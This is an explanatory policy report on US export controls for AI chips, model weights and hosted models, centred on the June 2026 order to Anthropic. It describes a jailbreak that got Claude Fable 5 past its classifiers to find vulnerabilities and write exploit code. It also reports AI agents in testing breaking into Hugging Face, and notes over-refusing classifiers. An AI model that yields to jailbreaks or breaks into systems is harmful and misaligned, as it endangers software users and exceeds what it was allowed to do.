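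How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A fixed limit may still help keep Chinese companies behind the leading developers, who by 2028 will also have better methods and will use them on far more chips. It is less useful against a particular dangerous ability, because the computing power needed for that ability will eventually fall below any fixed limit.

A customer could also rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data so often. Running a finished model for users is much easier to divide, since each request can go to a different site. The limit is therefore likely to work better against large training runs than against Chinese companies serving foreign users.

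### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The government considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

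Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement. In return, they must send the government monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They still need a licence to serve Chinese customers. The table shows how the two requirements combine.

| Operator's parent company | Location of the data centre | Customer | Does the supplier need a licence? |
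|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean | Malaysia | German bank | Yes, because of the location |
| American | Malaysia | German bank | No, but it must meet the reporting conditions |
| American | Malaysia | Chinese AI developer, above the limit | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese | Japan | Chinese AI developer, above the limit | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese | Japan | Chinese AI developer, below the limit | No |
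| Japanese | Japan | Chinese online shop's recommender system | No |

Even when a Malaysian data centre has no Chinese customers, whether it has to wait for licences depends on the operator's nationality. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls the result a "two-tier operating environment", in which local operators have to wait while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. The security argument for this is that American officials can question an American parent company and punish it at home, so they have less need to approve each shipment in advance. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors, and it gives the US government legal authority over more of the region's computing power.

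BIS also warned host countries that if they tolerate evasion, the United States may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their standing in the export control system. It may put the companies involved on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that need a licence to receive American technology. The warning matters because BIS cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent.

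### Reactions in Singapore, Malaysia and the industry

Governments in the region mostly promised to cooperate. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for passing American goods to China, and that Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Singapore said it does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls, and it was also seeking "trusted access" for its own companies.

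Two days after the announcement, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If Singapore becomes a model for other countries, its operators may get easier terms than the rule now gives them.

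Malaysia has more to lose, because it approved data centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved in that period. The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China. These figures, from *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), help to explain why Malaysia did not resist.

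Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government was also asking Washington to explain the requirements so that it could notify all 117 approved data centre projects. A week earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give Malaysian officials the right to inspect these data centres, which American officials do not have.

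After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry said on 24 November that it had told the country's investment authority to notify every operator and advise them not to host the listed companies, rent them space or provide them with services. This helped the United States because Malaysian officials have power over buildings in Malaysia and American officials do not.

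Investors are becoming more careful. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that money had not left Johor, but that projects that depend on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. A little over a week after the announcement, a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, speaking anonymously from Shanghai, guessed that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". He explained that some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity and set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

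Other operators are waiting to see whether the government changes the rule. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, said it was "still an interim rule". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

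### Finding out who the customer is

To apply the rule, an operator has to trace a customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. Garekar expects every data centre in Singapore to need an audit of its clients' direct and indirect owners. This is manageable for a customer like Alibaba, but much harder for a new company with a nominee director, owned through a holding company in a place where the public register contains little information. If a Singapore cloud company rents chips from the data centre and resells the capacity, the operator also has to find out about that company's customers, because the rule covers indirect access.

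Even the US government listed one of these companies, PT Megaspeed International, under the wrong country. The Entity List placed it under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that the company was not a Malaysian entity and had no data centre there, and Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The mistake did little harm, but BIS made it despite having investigated Megaspeed since 2024, and an ordinary operator has far less time and information.

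A company can also move its headquarters. A Chinese start-up could make a Singapore company its ultimate parent and move its management there while its engineers and investors stay in China. Officials would then have to decide whether the headquarters had really moved.

The "knowledge" standard determines how thoroughly suppliers and operators must investigate their customers. In American export law, a person knows something if she is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that she ignored the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A supplier that never asks who will use 10,000 chips is therefore taking a risk, but one that asks, gets a plausible false answer and has no reason to doubt it may have done nothing wrong. This is fair to honest companies, but it means that a customer who lies convincingly may still get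 access to the chips.

BIS has few people to check those answers. In 2025 it reportedly had only one export control officer for all of South-east Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone had 55 data centres in operation in November 2026. BIS will therefore depend on reports from operators and on local authorities. Cooperation between US and local authorities has not always gone well. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigation of server sales, despite repeated requests.

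The strongest pressure on operators to comply is their need for more chips. A data centre may be able to keep serving a Chinese customer without a licence after 17 February for as long as its present hardware lasts. But Nvidia brings out much faster chips every year or two, and an operator that cannot buy them will lose its other customers to competitors that can. An operator that plans to close after one large Chinese contract, or to switch to Huawei's chips, has much less reason to comply.

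## Controlling model weights: a rule that was never enforced

The remote access rule restricts renting chips but does not cover the weights that a customer trains on them and downloads. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest unpublished models abroad, and it would have capped the number of AI chips that most countries could buy.

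### Partners, China and everyone else

The rule began with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, then relaxed it for some countries.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | Generally no licence for companies based there | No licence for companies based there, if they meet security conditions |
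| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Brazil and Malaysia | Licences up to a cap | Presumption of denial |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China and the rest of Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial, as before | Presumption of denial |

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were partners, so the cap would have applied to a Polish company building a data centre in Warsaw but not to a German company building one in Berlin.

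Each country in the middle group could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The United States could double this cap if the country's government promised to protect the chips. A data centre company could apply for approved status and get its own allowance in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. These chips did not count towards the country's cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS set the company allowances to stay about a year behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

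American cloud companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single non-partner country.

The rule also restricted remote access to computing power, as the controls of November 2026 later did. To buy chips without a licence, a company in a partner country had to certify that it would not rent a customer from outside the group enough computing power to train one of the largest models.

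### A licence for a file

Category 4E091, a new entry on the US list of controlled technology, covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included later fine-tuning but not data collection. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for ability because, for a given design, models trained with more compute generally perform better. It acknowledged that better measures might become available.

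BIS argued that one leak could do permanent damage, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep using the model and pass on copies. It did not restrict smaller models because their weights were already stored all over the world. The rule also put no new limits on people abroad using the largest models over the internet.

The control also applied to weights made outside the United States if the data centre that produced them used chips covered by American export law. If the Chinese developer in the worked example had trained a closed model of this size in such a data centre in Malaysia, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to China, and BIS would normally have refused. If it had published the weights instead, it would have needed no licence, and its engineers in China could have downloaded them.

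### Why published weights were exempt

American export rules generally do not cover software or technology that is freely available to the public. BIS kept to that practice and did not control openly published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for the time being, publishing weights did more good than harm. For example, small research groups could study the safety of open models, and small companies had used them to build leading translation apps.

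The exemption left little reason to require a licence for a closed model weaker than the best open one, since anyone who might steal the closed model could download the open one instead. BIS therefore let the threshold rise with the best open model. It would exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match that open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching it took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence.

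Companies could also train a published model further and keep the result private. The extra training was exempt up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

The formula could raise the threshold above 10^26 but not lower it below that, so BIS would have had to amend the rule if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute.

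### Eighteen months between the announcement and the repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal and replace the rule. Kessler, who runs BIS, told his enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule since it was announced, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported.

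The announcement did not repeal the rule, however. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine what Commerce had done. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the department had only started the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

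BIS had sent a final rule to the White House on 26 February and withdrawn it about two weeks later, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS then aimed for the end of September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of the remote access rule and abolished 4E091 and most of the country system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and an exception for companies that manufacture or store them.

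Nobody ever had to obey the Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how well it worked. But later events let us check its main assumption, that 10^26 operations would separate the most dangerous models from the rest.

### Would the threshold have caught the leading models?

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's internal training data in response to a similar release by OpenAI (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

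If the Diffusion Rule had been in force, Anthropic could therefore have sent the weights of most of its new models abroad without a 4E091 licence. The rule might still have covered the most capable ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more training compute.

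The chip caps also look too high. BIS wanted the middle group to be able to train "any AI models short of the frontier". If 50,000 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, the rate assumed for the remote access limit, they can perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A country that used its whole basic allowance for one cluster could have trained a model as large as most of the 2026 Claude models. It would have lacked Anthropic's methods, which probably matter more than the last few thousand chips.

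The exemption for further training of open models could also have been a large gap. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement came from later training. Anthropic has not said how many operations that took, but a company that did the same to an open model might have stayed within the exemption.

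Anthropic now favours a lower threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left outside regulation a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American site where people share models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

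Cutting the threshold tenfold would help only for a while. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make up for the cut in about 15 months, and at a threefold gain they would do so in 25 months. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, and a threshold based on training does not count that extra work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts at each answer.

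### How far behind are open models?

Companies in several countries have published strong open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States. If the US government banned publication, it could enforce the ban against Meta and OpenAI, and perhaps against Mistral through its American business. It could do little to DeepSeek beyond restricting its access to chips.

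In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on its combined index of benchmarks. A year earlier, using different methods, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models if their developers train with well-known tests in mind.

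How long a control like 4E091 would cover a new closed model depends on the size of the gap. With a gap of three months, an open model would typically match the closed model in about that time, and the closed model would then drop out of the category. The licence would therefore have delayed foreign access only briefly, though the delay could still have been useful if companies and governments spent it repairing software that the new model could attack.

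### The files for a plastic gun

Nobody has yet gone to court over an American order to stop publishing model weights. The closest precedent concerns 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing the parts of a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told Wilson to take them down because he might have exported munitions data without a licence. He complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites.

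Wilson's group sued in 2015, arguing that the government was violating its freedom of speech. The following year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, voted two to one not to suspend the restrictions while the case went on. The majority reasoned that if the court wrongly delayed publication, Wilson could still publish later, but if it wrongly allowed publication, foreigners would have the files for good. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

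The State Department changed its position in 2018 and settled, agreeing to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication on 31 July, the day before Wilson planned to publish.

In 2020 the government moved control of many ordinary firearms to the Commerce Department, whose rules normally exempt published files. Commerce made an exception for gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool, so posting them online still requires a licence. The states wanted the stricter munitions rules and persuaded the Seattle judge to block the transfer for these files. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision. The exception took effect, which ended the dispute, and no appeals court in these export cases decided whether the First Amendment allows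 it.

Commerce can therefore withdraw the publication exemption for a particular kind of file, and it could try to do the same for weights. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help the government, since weights are just as hard to recall. But the government would find it harder to show that the rule was narrow, because a gun file has one main use, whereas most people who download a language model want it for translation, programming or research. Publishers of weights have a weaker claim to free speech than publishers of encryption source code had, but no court has tested that claim. The licence requirement for gun files did nothing about the copies that had spread in 2013.

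### After publication

A government can order a website in its territory to remove a model. In the worked example, the United States could act against the American firm that hosts the weights, and German users would lose the most convenient place to get them. But anyone who already had the file could upload it elsewhere, such as to ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba. Hosting is about as easy to replace as the spammers' domain names were.

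The hardware needed to run a large model is harder to replace. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and stores each in one byte, so the file is about 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy needs at least nine H100s, and operators would normally use two servers with eight each. Few individuals own such machines, though a company or university can buy or rent them. A compute provider could refuse a customer it knew to be using the model for crime, but it normally cannot see what a customer is running. Engineers can also compress a model, or use its answers to train a smaller one that runs on a home computer.

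A government can also still regulate the next release from a developer based in its country. Other people can fine-tune published weights, but a much better model usually requires another large training run by a company with staff, money and chips. That company's home government can require safety tests before it publishes again, or forbid publication. China has this power over the developers of the strongest Chinese models, so American officials would have to persuade Beijing or make the next training run harder by withholding chips.

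### Do open weights make compute controls obsolete?

According to Ansari, Alexander argues that efficient, capable open-weight models make controls on compute partly obsolete, because people no longer have to go through a few big cloud companies to use advanced AI.

backslashN drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figures. A proposal called Plan A would let researchers share better training methods openly, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, clusters too small to monitor could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread added that secret projects would be easier, so an international pause could not last as long.

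Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. A rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it, or about 33,000 H100s for 90 days. His numbers are an outsider's guesses, but a cluster of that size is hard to hide and hard to assemble from smuggled servers. According to Ansari, Gomes also argues that restricting open weights without governing hardware would only move the risk elsewhere.

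The critics are right that chip controls cannot take back an ability that someone has already published. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes a published model's built-in safeguards, so those cannot be relied on either. But chip controls can still delay the next model and limit how widely a company uses the present one. Under the remote access limit, a Chinese customer can use about 760 H100s, enough to run 47 copies of DeepSeek's V3 on 16 chips each. This limit would seriously hinder a company with millions of users, but a small group that wanted help with a single cyberattack would need only one copy.

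## Cutting off foreign users: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

A developer that hosts its model can cut off users at any time, which it cannot do to people who already have a copy of the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models. Anthropic complied within hours, but the only way it found to do so was to cut off Americans too.

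### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

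At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In American export law, a foreign person is a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, even one employed by Anthropic.

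Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running.

Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

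Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

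### How serious was the security flaw?

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets the model past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that the export controls came within two hours of the refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

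Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow, that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

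If those tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, while its most important product was offline. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic's position. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

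In his letter, Lutnick said the danger was use by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but he did not explain how the jailbreak would help them. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

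Officials might reasonably cut off access before settling the technical dispute, because an attacker who has already obtained working code will keep it. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents this argument as one of two readings of the order and calls the government's case persuasive. But the argument supports withdrawing the model from everyone, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Lutnick's order allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

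Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. However, the government also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June without receiving a legal order.

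### A letter that binds one company

The US Commerce Department can control a product by publishing a rule that describes it, as it did with AI chips. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, and nobody else gets notice or a chance to comment.

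Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a wider public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds the method familiar but this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it named no particular buyer and covered every foreigner in the world.

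Lutnick cited two powers. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

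The order could cover people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. If a chip designer in California shows a controlled blueprint to a German colleague in the same office, that counts as an export to Germany.

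### Is answering a question an export?

The blueprint example works because the colleague learns how to make the chip. A person who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

BIS's record supports this view. Besides its 2009 and 2014 opinions on rented computing power, BIS issued a similar one in 2011, and all three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology alone was not a release. The law firm also notes that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that legislators thought BIS still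 lacked this power.

Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy much of what a model can do without its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of software a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model controlled.

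The comparison is good but not conclusive. Officials wrote the object code exception when reverse engineering was slow and inefficient. If distillation turns out to be cheap and effective, Commerce would have good reason to treat it differently, though the department would normally do so by changing the regulations.

It was also unclear exactly what Commerce was controlling. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown observes that Lutnick never identified such an item. The unenforced category for model weights, 4E091, would not have solved this problem, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights.

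The order's scope is the hardest part to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about those users, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. The requirement covers even people who are not a plausible route to Russian military intelligence, such as a nurse in Toronto.

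Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had worked on national security at the Justice Department, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, though he doubted that remote use of a model was an export. He wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. Later analyses, which could draw on the letter's wording, were more sceptical. The order probably went beyond the law for ordinary users, but it had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

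On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had used Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later. He had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, so Anthropic had strong reason not to wait for a ruling. The doubts about his authority therefore made no practical difference during the 18 days the order was in force. In November, BIS restricted chip rentals by licensing the hardware and did not rely on the same legal theory.

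### When the answer itself is controlled

Commerce might have had a stronger case if it had controlled particular answers. If a model explains how to build a controlled radar component, the text may count as technology no matter who or what wrote it, and the user receives it. Rozenshtein thought this argument could extend to outputs that help carry out a cyberattack.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute and an expert on munitions controls. They asked models from four leading American developers about several kinds of military equipment, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably need an export licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so they could not say how accurate the information was.

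The company that runs the model is most likely the exporter in such a case, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. The foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties under these rules do not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model.

Complying would be very difficult. Experts can spend hours deciding whether one document is controlled, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same paragraph might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in Texas, and be forbidden to a Russian in Moscow. A model would have to make that decision in seconds, for a user who may be lying about their location. It would also have to determine whether the information was already public, since published information is generally exempt.

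A narrower rule could still work. Anthropic's classifiers already block whole categories of hacking requests from everyone, so the company does not have to know a user's nationality. But they also refuse legitimate work. Anthropic says the classifier it trained in June blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, but that classifier also stops more harmless requests from programmers.

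### Sorting customers by passport

Anthropic said it shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could estimate which country a user was in, as the experts in the Yahoo case had done, but blocking every connection from abroad would not have cut off a Canadian student in Boston, whom the order also covered.

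Many users also have no account with Anthropic. A business can connect its own software to Claude through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. When an insurance company's employee asks the company's Claude-based assistant a question, Anthropic may see only the company's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that such a connection could lead to deemed exports if foreign staff used it, or if an automated agent passed on their requests.

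With more time, Anthropic could have asked people for passports, much as banks do. Its business customers would have had to check their own employees. Even then, if 100 million of a provider's users were foreigners and its checks stopped 99 percent of them, a million would still get through, and each could put the provider in breach. Judge Gomez had been willing to accept a filter that missed one French user in ten, but a company facing criminal penalties could not assume that Lutnick would accept a similar error rate.

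In the partial release of 26 June, Commerce approved organisations by name and let all their employees, including foreign nationals, use Mythos 5. This was far easier to apply than a nationality test, because Anthropic had to check about 100 institutions instead of the nationality of millions of users. It also restored access for some of Anthropic's own researchers, whom the order had barred from the model that the government wanted repaired. The same approach would not suit a consumer product like Fable 5.

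### Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already excluded some foreign customers before the order. It did not sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended that ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. This person-based restriction resembles the headquarters test that BIS applies to chips, but a private company imposed it. The table compares it with the June order.

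| Customer | Anthropic's ownership ban | The June order, without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai | Blocked | Blocked |
| A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company, with American staff in the United States | Blocked | Allowed |
| A German engineer on a work visa in California | Allowed | Blocked |
| A nurse in Toronto | Allowed | Blocked |

The ownership ban targets Chinese rivals much more precisely and affects fewer people. A provider can also investigate ownership when a business signs a contract, but would have to check nationality for each person who uses the account.

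It is harder to tell how often the ban works, because nobody can count the accounts that Anthropic never noticed. A company can hide by opening accounts through individuals or resellers and disguising its location with a VPN. Anthropic has repeatedly complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from Claude by querying it systematically. These complaints show that Anthropic can detect some forbidden use, but also that users had collected answers before it did.

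According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic had chosen a small group of customers and knew who they were. Better identity checks would not have resolved the disagreement, which was about how closely a customer could be linked to China.

Anthropic can tolerate these gaps because it wrote the ban itself. It can close a suspicious account, apologise for a mistake and improve its methods. If the government turned the same ban into law and punished providers for every banned customer they missed, they would have reason to turn away any customer whose ownership was unclear.

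### Was this PGP again?

Michael cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent for controls on AI companies. Those limits did not keep the encryption program PGP in the United States, so critics can use the same precedent against him. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the legal site Lawfare, argue more broadly that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI.

The comparison with PGP fails mainly because, as Rozenshtein notes, the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its foreign users had no copy to keep running, and nobody could post one on a Norwegian website. The government could also easily identify who was responsible, and it sent one letter to a company with offices, staff and plans to sell shares to the public.

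However, the model's answers do leave the servers. Anyone who had obtained exploit code on 10 June still had it on 13 June, and a rival that had collected enough answers could keep training on them.

Whether foreigners had a good substitute depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. If it only gave access to abilities that Kimi K2.7 already had, the order was as futile as the PGP controls, because a foreign hacker could switch to the Chinese model or to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was allowed to keep selling abroad. If the jailbreak could give access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered unmatched, the order denied attackers something they could not replace.

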